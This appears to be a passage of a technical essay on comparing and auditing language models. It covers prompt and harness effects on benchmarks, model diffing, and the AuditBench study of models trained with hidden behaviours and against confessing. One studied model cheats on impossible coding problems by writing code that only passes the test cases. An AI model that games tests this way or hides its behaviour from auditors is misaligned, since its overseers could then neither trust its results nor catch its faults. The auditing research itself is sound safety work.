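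On GSM8K, reasoning had the opposite effect, and the reliable share rose by more than accuracy did at all six model sizes. This is evidence against treating consistency as a general trait of a model, since reasoning made the same models more dependable at school mathematics but less dependable on general knowledge.

### A common prompt, an average or the best effort

Evaluators either give every model the same prompt, average over several prompts, or find the prompt that works best for each model. These policies can produce different winners from the same data, as in this example with invented numbers.

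| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 62% | 64% | 70% |
| Model B | 66% | 68% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Model C | 55% | 58% | 76% | 63% | 76% |

A scores highest if prompt 1 is the common prompt, B has the highest average, and C has the highest best score. Testing more questions would not resolve this disagreement, because each policy measures something different.

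Testing every model with the same prompt shows which one does best with that prompt. This is what a company needs if it has already written its product's prompt and only wants to choose a model. The result is also easy to reproduce. But it supports a general claim about the models only if their order would be much the same under other prompts, and Grok's ranks show that it may not be.

An average shows which model does best for a user who picks a prompt at random from the evaluator's set, so the result depends on who chose the set and how much weight each prompt received. Faghih and colleagues weighted all their machine-written phrasings equally. They acknowledge that real users may phrase things differently and suggest weighting phrasings by how often people use them.

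Each model's best score across prompts shows what it can do once someone has learned to use it well. This may matter to a buyer with a team of engineers, or to a safety evaluator worried about what a skilled attacker could achieve. The main weakness of this measure is that choosing the best of several scores also selects for luck. If ten prompts are equally good and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the highest will be about 3 points too high on average. Trying ten prompts on one model and only one on another therefore inflates the first model's score relative to the second's. Evaluators can correct this by putting the same effort into each model and then testing the chosen prompts on fresh questions.

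In its post, Epoch AI recommends running models in a common scaffold to compare them, and testing the developers' own products to find out what the best systems can do. The choice of scaffold has large effects on tests of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch AI also warns that tailoring the scaffold to each model makes direct comparisons difficult, because the evaluator may end up tuning the scaffold to the benchmark.

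Averaging makes a score more precise, but it does not correct a fault in elicitation that affects every attempt. Several companies host the same open-weight models, and Epoch AI's tests found that scores on GPQA-Diamond varied with the host. Some hosts cut responses short or rejected requests when they were busy, and the test counted these as wrong answers. In one case, an intermediary service failed to pass the correct setting for reasoning effort to the host, so gpt-oss performed alike at all three levels.

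Safety filters raise a similar issue for best-effort comparisons. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran its GDPx test of professional tasks with each model in its own agent software where possible. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%. When SemiAnalysis left out three fields where filters had interfered, Astra moved into first place. The full ranking is more useful for choosing a product, because customers have to work with the filters in place. The ranking without those fields is a better measure of ability in the fields that remain.

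### How the answer format changes measured preferences

The options a model may choose from are also part of the elicitation protocol. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) varied them in *Mind the Gap*, a study of whether 24 models act on the values they endorse. They measured each model's stated preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and its revealed preferences by giving it 3,000 moral dilemmas with two possible actions. They ranked 16 values by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

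In the forced format, the model had to pick one of two options. In the expanded format, it could also answer that it had no preference or that the answer depended on the situation. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
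| Expanded | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

The answer format also affected whether more capable models appeared more consistent. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the rank correlation between capability and consistency was −0.20 with forced answers throughout, 0.58 when only the stated preferences allowed neutrality, and −0.04 when both did. Only the 0.58 correlation was statistically significant. Researchers who used only that format might have concluded that more capable models follow their stated values more closely.

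Mahajan and colleagues' explanation for the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is plausible. When a model barely distinguishes two values, a forced choice between them is close to arbitrary, and the expanded format lets the model leave such choices out. Many models gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, which left too few definite choices for a reliable ranking, so the low correlations in the last row do not show that the models ignore their values.

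The three correlations describe different things, so averaging them would make little sense. One of the clearest differences between the models is how often they give neutral answers, which the rankings discard. Llama models mostly kept choosing a side when they could decline, while some small Mistral models were neutral on nearly every dilemma. Evaluators comparing how decisive models are should report the rate of neutral answers.

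### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

One of the largest recorded effects of a protocol comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (also called scaffolds) and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

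The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
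| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's summary leads with Astra's best score on each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, switching harnesses changed Astra's score by 35.9 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives scores on the Standard harness of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness effect is therefore larger than the gap between Astra and Opus 5 (32.5 points) or between Opus 5 and Sol (22.4), but smaller than the gap between Astra and Sol (54.9). Several news reports, including The Next Web's first one, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and so counted the effect of the harness as progress between models.

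The average of Astra's two scores at maximum effort would be about 81%, which doesn't represent its performance in either setup. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare developers, and the Provider Adapter a test of how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both results.

The Provider Adapter results also have a ceiling effect. Astra's scores at the six effort levels span 45 points on the Standard harness but only 3 on the Provider Adapter. A protocol that brings out a model's full ability can therefore make a benchmark less useful for comparing models.

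OpenAI argues that its models score below their ability with the simple interface. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published before Astra's release, reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but its explanation is credible because a model that loses its plan after every move will struggle to learn a game.

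The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's is an official result, so the comparison does not show that Sol is better. The Decoder also reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that different settings for different developers could make comparisons unequal, but thinks this is acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

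Some rule of this kind is necessary because a harness can account for much of a system's score. A best-effort comparison with no limits on the harness could rank the engineers who built the harnesses rather than the AI systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness with as much human intelligence as possible built into it, which scores 95.3% on the public games. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

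### Evidence that would settle the issue

Averaging over phrasings loses a real difference only if consistency is stable enough to measure. A simple measure of consistency is the chance that a model that answers one phrasing correctly will also answer a second correctly. This equals Reliable@2 divided by the mean accessibility. For the invented models with equal averages, it is 100% for A and 50% for B.

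An evaluator could calculate this index for many models, once on each half of a benchmark's questions, with different phrasings and several attempts at each. Models with higher averages will usually have a higher index too, so the evaluator would have to compare models of similar accuracy. If the same models were more consistent on both halves, and the repeated attempts ruled out luck, averaging would be removing a real difference between models. If a model's rank on one half did not predict its rank on the other, nothing useful would be lost by averaging. Faghih and colleagues have released their models' full answers, so researchers could begin this check without running any models, although most of the data have only one attempt per phrasing.

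For harnesses, the missing experiment is to run Astra, Opus 5 and Sol on the same games at comparable effort, both with the common interface and with each developer's own features. Sol gained 25 points from OpenAI's settings and Astra gained 36 from the Provider Adapter, but on different sets of games, so these figures don't show whether one model benefits more. The experiment would show whether the choice of harness changes the models' ranking or only their scores. If it changes the ranking, anyone who claims that one model is better would have to name the harness.

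## Whether an audit can find differences that nobody specified in advance

Even with fair prompts and a fair harness, an evaluator compares two models only on what the test covers. A fixed benchmark can miss a difference because none of its items brings out the behaviour, or because its scoring rule doesn't count it. A test of school mathematics won't show that one model gives reckless financial advice. If it marks only final answers, it also won't show that only one model explains its working.

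Updates to a model can cause differences that nobody specified in advance. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that comparing the old and new versions might have caught the change before release. They use model diffing, which looks for differences between two models without a prior list of behaviours to check.

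### Comparing answers to ordinary prompts

The simplest kind of model diffing uses only the models' outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two such methods in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. For each pair of models, they recorded one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

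In one pipeline, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt. A program then hides which model each description refers to, converts the descriptions into vectors that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones. Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The program assigns each hypothesis to the model that most descriptions in the group refer to, but drops the group if fewer than 65% refer to that model.

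The other pipeline uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it reads) as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the markup for a table. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads both models' answers, and the autoencoder records which features become active. The pipeline selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers, and Gemini turns them into 40 hypotheses.

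Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, Gemini saw the two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and decided which one fitted the hypothesis better or whether neither did. This gives two measures:

frequency = share of prompts on which the judge chose one of the answers

accuracy = share of those choices that matched the model named in the hypothesis

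They added three other measures. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original prompts. For the other two, three language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and abstraction. A claim about punctuation scores low on abstraction, and a claim about how a model reasons scores high.

Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one score:

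score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always comes from the predicted model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but comes from the predicted model only 55% of the time. Someone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour would care about the first and could probably ignore the second, so it makes sense to report how often a behaviour appears separately from how often it comes from the predicted model.

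The table gives some of the language-model pipeline's hypotheses.

| Models compared | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a version trained on risky financial advice | Trained version gives harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Same pair | Trained version gives shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume the user is a woman | Trained version gives shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
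| Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Newer release uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Same pair | Newer release uses headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The harmful advice appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts, but the judge attributed it to the right model all 17 times. Random guessing would do that about once in 131,000 tries, so a rare difference can still be well established. Simple counts confirmed other findings. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between the two Gemini releases, and the average length of Qwen's answers fell from 496 tokens to 68 after the training.

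The two pipelines had similar accuracy and frequency overall, although the autoencoder was more accurate on the Gemini releases (72.3% against 63.4%). They differed more clearly in how abstract their findings were. The language model reported that the newer Gemini used tables, while the autoencoder reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Most users would find the language model's version more helpful, but a developer looking for a formatting bug might prefer the autoencoder's.

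Neither pipeline discovered that the altered Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. The model did so when asked what to wear to a wedding, but few people in WildChat ask such questions. Kempf and colleagues found only 57 of the 1,000 prompts suitable for revealing the assumption. They drew 200 answers to each of these from both versions of Gemma. The assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of either version's answers, and the two rates did not differ significantly. The five measures don't reflect this failure, because they assess only the hypotheses a pipeline produces.

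### How many prompts a rare behaviour needs

A behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 random prompts (1 − 0.999^1,000), compared with 10% for one that occurs on one prompt in 10,000. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 prompts for the more common behaviour and 30,000 for the rarer one.

One appearance of a behaviour is also too little to show that two models differ. If both were equally prone to it, five appearances would all come from the same model 6% of the time, so the evaluator would need at least six from one model and none from the other to pass the usual 5% threshold. If one model shows the behaviour on one prompt in 1,000 and the other never does, the evaluator would need about 10,500 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least six times.

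Rerunning a suspicious prompt many times on both models takes far fewer resources, but someone has to notice the prompt first. A pipeline that groups recurring differences is likely to discard a difference that appears only once.

Better-chosen prompts can improve these odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a behaviour occurs on one request in 10,000 overall but on one in 20 requests about visas. Sixty requests about visas would then have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once, but nobody knows in advance to ask about visas. One way to choose prompts is to use scenarios that force a model to choose between values, but these mostly reveal differences in values.

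### Comparing predictions and internal features

Researchers with more access to the models can learn more from each piece of text. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares the probabilities that two models assign to every word of the same existing documents. The models don't generate answers, so random variation between attempts doesn't affect the results.

They used about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources. For each word, they combined a vector representing its meaning in context with the two models' probabilities for it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these combinations, which produced groups of words that appear in similar contexts and that one model predicts better than the other. They kept the groups where the typical gap in probability was large enough, and another language model described each one. One group contained the word "were" in phrases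 such as "if you were".

In these results, average scores hid many differences between models. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had nearly the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (9.86 and 9.80 for the smaller pair, 8.77 and 8.76 for the larger). Yet comparing the two families produced more distinct features than comparing model sizes or comparing models before and after chat training. Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo at semicolons and some kinds of spacing. In another comparison, chat training made the smaller Llama model much worse on average, but the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features.

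Tjuatja and Neubig found the features in the same text they used to train the autoencoder, so the differences might not hold elsewhere. To check this, they let the larger Llama and OLMo models write freely and counted eight strings in 500 texts from each. Six of the eight were significantly more common in the output of the predicted model, while chance alone would produce fewer than one. The differences therefore seem real, but many would matter little to a user.

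A crosscoder compares the models' activations instead of their predictions. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models that read the same text, and learns one set of features for both. Each feature has a pattern of activations in model A and another in model B, and the sizes of these patterns show which model the feature belongs to:

share in A = size of A's pattern/(size of A's pattern + size of B's pattern)

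A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to A, and a value near 0.5 means the models share it. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model and prevent the other model from using them. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version generally recovered more of the exclusive concepts but produced more false positives.

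They were also the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures, which is necessary for comparing models from different developers. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen feature linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening or weakening it during generation changed how much the model censored sensitive topics. Strengthening a feature exclusive to Llama produced claims of American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen feature and missed the Llama one.

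These experiments show that the features can influence what the models write, but not how often the models differ in normal use. The number of exclusive features is also weak evidence of a difference, because the researchers choose it before training. A crosscoder that compared a model with itself would probably still fill the places reserved for exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check each feature by translating it into the other model with a separately trained linear map. If the translated feature produces the same behaviour there, it is not exclusive.

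Crosscoders need access to both models' activations, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models.

### Agents that choose their own prompts

All these methods depend on a collection of text chosen beforehand. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a more active search by a diffing agent, a language model that can send prompts to two other models and examine their answers. The agent begins with one of 50 simple requests, then has ten turns to explore, and can get up to five answers from each model to each prompt. When it finds a pattern, it must state what differs and when, try to refute that hypothesis with new prompts, and then report either a confirmed difference or none.

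Google DeepMind ran 50 investigations on each of several pairs of Gemini models. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about male heroes and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both sex and name. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. A benchmark author probably wouldn't have written items for either difference in advance. Another model picked these findings as among the most interesting, so they don't show what a typical investigation produces. Google DeepMind reports that the findings held up in spot checks.

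To measure the agent's success, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as replying in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. The agent was much better at finding the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one test, the altered model reversed its usual indentation of Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change in indentation but didn't connect it to animals, so a developer who relied on its report would expect the change in all Python code.

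An agent that could see only one model did worse on nearly all the subtle changes. In the indentation test, it missed the indentation and reported that the model kept naming cats and dogs Barnaby. This is good evidence for comparing models directly, because two-space indentation looks normal unless the agent can see that another version uses four.

The diffing agent also failed to find the Gemma model's assumption about women. It reported instead that the altered model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to identify itself as an AI. These differences do seem real. Google DeepMind argues that the altered model was a poor test, because its training had caused more obvious differences than the intended one. But an audit of a commercial update could face the same problem, since a conspicuous change in style could lead the agent to miss a subtler change that matters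 more.

*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent-like process for writing new test items. It starts with the target model's answers to an existing benchmark, including its written reasoning. A second model, the profiler, looks for patterns in the mistakes, proposes a weakness and writes new questions to test it. The process keeps varied questions that the target model gets wrong and groups them into tasks with plain descriptions. Brown and colleagues found that o3-mini was prone to accept a false claim if the prompt repeated it, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet associated progress in quantum computing too closely with progress towards artificial general intelligence.

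A model's weakness is a difference only if other models don't share it. Weaker models usually also failed questions written to make a strong model fail. Brown and colleagues therefore prioritized tasks on which five models ranked differently than on the original benchmark. Such changes in ranking are a form of model-by-item interaction.

Even then, the comparison is unfair to the model that the profiler targeted, because the process keeps only questions that this model failed. An evaluator should write new questions for each task and give them to every model, then repeat the process with each of the other models as the target. Task elicitation also stays within the subject of the original benchmark, so it is better suited to finding unknown weaknesses in that subject than to finding new subjects to test.

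### Comparing a model with itself

A search that always finds something can't show whether two models differ. The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on two copies of the same model, where any difference it reports is a false positive. Google DeepMind did this with its diffing agent and found a generally low false-positive rate, which the researchers thought they could reduce further by having a separate agent check each hypothesis.

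The false-positive rate matters most when two models are nearly the same. Suppose 50 investigations comparing a model with itself produce three false reports of a difference. If 50 investigations comparing two different versions produce 45 reports, about three of those might be false. If they produce only five reports, about three might still be false, which is more than half.

An agent told to be sceptical can still mistake chance patterns for real differences. Google DeepMind's instructions set a 5% significance level, but an agent that considers 20 independent patterns has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes by luck. The grouping step in the language-model pipeline has a similar weakness. In about a third of groups of ten descriptions, one model will account for at least seven by chance, which is enough to pass the 65% filter.

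Kempf and colleagues' test on new prompts provides some protection against chance patterns, because a hypothesis that describes one should be accurate only about 50% of the time. The language-model pipeline's hypotheses about the two Gemini releases had an average accuracy of 63.4%, so some of them may be no better than chance. A same-model comparison would show how many such hypotheses the pipeline usually produces.

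The control has to include the same sources of variation as the real comparison. If the evaluator tests the two versions weeks apart or through different hosts, it should test the two copies in the control the same way. Otherwise, the agent may mistake a change in the service for a change in the model, which is also a risk with border inputs.

BehaviorBox would pass a same-model control too easily, because a model assigns almost identical probabilities to the same text each time. A more demanding control for such methods would compare two models trained the same way from different random starting values.

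### Models with planted behaviours

A same-model comparison measures false alarms but not missed differences. To measure those, researchers need models with differences that they know about and the auditor doesn't. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by training Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, each model with one of 14. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another has a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

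Each behaviour appears in four models. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled it through either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with a model and use one other tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

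Three of the tools make a model write something other than an ordinary reply. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, it continues a piece of text outside the chat format. Each tool had a basic version, where the agent wrote the inputs itself, and an assisted version, where another model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once.

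| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Basic versions of the three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Each rate comes from 896 audits, which would give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points if the audits were independent. The true uncertainty is larger, because the audits cover only 14 behaviours. The assisted tools still have a substantial advantage over ordinary chat, but the order of the three tools is uncertain.

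This advantage depended heavily on how the models were trained. Assisted text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse. With 224 audits per tool in this group, a gap of 2.1 points could easily be due to chance. Nobody knows which kind of model is more like a commercial model with an accidental fault, so the higher figures may be too optimistic.

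Tools that read the models' activations were less successful overall than the assisted tools, but they sometimes made a large difference. One group of models expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In the version that learned from documents and had the weaker training, ordinary chat uncovered this in one audit out of 16, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight. Assisted prefilling and text completion each uncovered it 15 times.

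Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool reveals useful evidence but doesn't improve the audit. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered basic text completion, the agent never called it. It also often prefilled answers with words the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools also distracted the agent. In audits where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without Petri, and in half of those audits its questions tested ideas from the summaries. This helped it identify models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 without Petri. But its success with models that care strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 audits to 37.

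In other cases, the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Recognising evidence of a known behaviour is easier than inferring an unknown behaviour from the same evidence, so developers should test an auditing tool together with the person or agent who will use it.

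The success rates also leave out false alarms. An agent that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as successful in AuditBench, but in a real audit nobody would know which guess was correct. Repeating the audits on the unmodified Llama model would show how often guesses match one of the 14 behaviours by luck.

AuditBench also uncovered a fault that nobody had set out to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behaviour, and it found that some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. A targeted search found this in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all from models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was a mistake in the training data. After the researchers corrected the data, the rate in the worst affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% of responses, and they repeated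 their experiments with the corrected models. This is one of the better arguments for open-ended auditing, because the fault was common and the researchers could trace and fix it.

### Audits of successive commercial models

Developers now report audits of this kind in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model plays the user and controls the simulated situation, and another scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. The conversations can take unexpected turns, but people write the scenarios and choose the dimensions, so the audit can still miss a change that shows up in neither.

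An audit of this size can detect fairly small changes in common behaviours. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of one model's sessions and 2% of another's. The gap would be 2.8 standard errors if the sessions were independent, but only 2.0 if the two sessions for each scenario always gave the same result. With 30 dimensions tested at the 5% level, two identical models would show one or two significant differences on average, unless the developer corrected for the number of tests.

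Readers often can't tell whether a stated difference is larger than its uncertainty. In the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the election integrity results are slightly lower than those for Opus 5 but within the margin of error, so they are not evidence of a change. The summary also mentions a slightly lower rate of harmless responses, an improvement in conversations about biological weapons and a regression on surveillance, but gives no figures or intervals for them. Readers would need to check the intervals before treating these differences as established.

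Broader claims are even harder to test. According to *Section 4a*, another outside summary, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin", which does not necessarily mean a statistically significant one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates the alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, a judgement that no single error bar could cover.

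Real traffic gives a better estimate of how often a behaviour occurs than handwritten scenarios do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. But even with realistic prompts, the responses still have to be graded accurately. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 with earlier models on prompts that resemble real use. The newer model seemed to pretend to be human more often and to give more overconfident answers, but it fabricated fewer tool results. OpenAI thought the grader might have wrongly flagged one model's responses more often than another's. Mowshowitz replies that a developer without time to investigate this should assume the worst.

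Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of one model's harmless answers and 4% of another's because their styles differ. The audit would report a gap of two percentage points between models that behave equally well, and a larger sample would make the gap look more certain. Comparing a model with itself would not expose this error, because the grader would make it equally often on both copies. To detect it, people who don't know which model wrote each answer would have to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers from each model.

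## What a test designed to detect differences needs

Before running any model, an evaluator has to decide the purpose of the comparison and the smallest difference that would matter. A company might switch models for a gain of three percentage points but not for one. Each of the four possible purposes calls for different items, prompts and statistics.

| Aim | Items | Elicitation | What to report |
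|---|---|---|---|
| Rank systems | One shared set that separates models of the relevant level | The same several prompts for every model, or equal tuning effort for each | Paired gap with its interval, and the generalizability coefficient |
| Describe profiles | A balanced spread of topics, including items that don't fit the main ranking | The same prompts, with answer labels and scale directions balanced | Each model's departures from its own average, with their reliability |
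| Detect change | A fixed set, including items the old version always passes | Identical settings, with runs of both versions interleaved | Changes on single items, compared with the old version's variation between runs |
| Discover differences | New inputs from a search | Varied prompts, then fresh attempts at each finding | Confirmed differences, their frequency on unselected inputs, and false reports from comparing a model with itself |

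To rank systems, for example, the evaluator next runs a small pilot, estimates how much variation each source contributes, calculates which design would be precise enough, and checks the finished test on new items.

### The smallest difference that matters

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) proposes a simple check on whether a benchmark is long enough. The resolution ratio is the number of items in the benchmark divided by the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a particular gap. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark is too short for that gap.

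On HellaSwag, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are 0.46 points apart over 10,042 items. This difference is barely significant in a standard paired test (p = 0.049), but the resolution ratio is only about one half. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs had a ratio below 1. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number to six.

These ratios use the gap observed on the benchmark, so they are another way of writing the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. To plan a test, the evaluator should instead use the smallest gap that would change a decision, chosen before seeing any results.

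Software for this calculation is easy to misuse. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, and their results on the same items have a correlation of 0.3. A paired comparison then needs 1,028 items. Kotawala shows that multiplying the output of a common calculator for separate groups by one minus the correlation gives 515, about half the correct number.

### A fully crossed pilot

In a fully crossed pilot, every model answers every item under every prompt, at least twice. Ten models, 50 items, four prompts and two attempts would take 4,000 calls. The second attempt lets researchers separate real interactions from luck. The pilot models should be about as similar to each other as the models in the final comparison, because a more varied set would make the design look more reliable than it is.

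The prompts must also ask for the same thing. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested models on MMLU with four prompts and got accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth prompt because it changed the answer format, not just the wording.

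Repeated attempts can fail unnoticed if the service handling the requests returns stored responses instead of new ones. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), language models graded the same answers three times each. At first, the service returned a stored copy of the earlier response 99.8% of the time, which made the graders look perfectly consistent. Response identifiers revealed the problem, so a pilot should record them.

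### Calculating the design

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, uses the pilot's variance components to predict how reliable any planned test would be. With one attempt per combination of item and prompt, the generalizability coefficient for a ranking is

coefficient = model/(model + model-by-item/items + model-by-prompt/prompts + residual/(items × prompts))

where each name stands for a variance. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the test always ranks the models in the same order. As in any ranking on shared items and prompts, the formula leaves out item difficulty and the general effect of each prompt.

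A hypothetical pilot gives variances of 0.0004 for models, 0.04 for the model-by-item interaction, 0.0009 for the model-by-prompt interaction and 0.08 for the residual. The evaluator can make up to 1,000 calls per model.

| Design | Model-by-item | Model-by-prompt | Residual | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 prompt | 0.04/1,000 = 0.00004 | 0.0009/1 = 0.0009 | 0.08/1,000 = 0.00008 | 0.0004/0.00142 = 0.28 |
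| 200 items, 5 prompts | 0.04/200 = 0.0002 | 0.0009/5 = 0.00018 | 0.08/1,000 = 0.00008 | 0.0004/0.00086 = 0.47 |
| 100 items, 10 prompts | 0.04/100 = 0.0004 | 0.0009/10 = 0.00009 | 0.08/1,000 = 0.00008 | 0.0004/0.00097 = 0.41 |

With a single prompt, nearly all the error comes from how well each model suits that prompt, and adding items would not reduce it. Going from five prompts to ten leaves room for half as many items, which adds more error than the extra prompts remove.

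Even the best of these designs has little power to detect typical gaps between models. Its error variance is 0.00046, so the measured gap between two models has a standard error of √(2 × 0.00046), or 3.0 points. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a true gap must be about 8.5 points, but the models' true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points.

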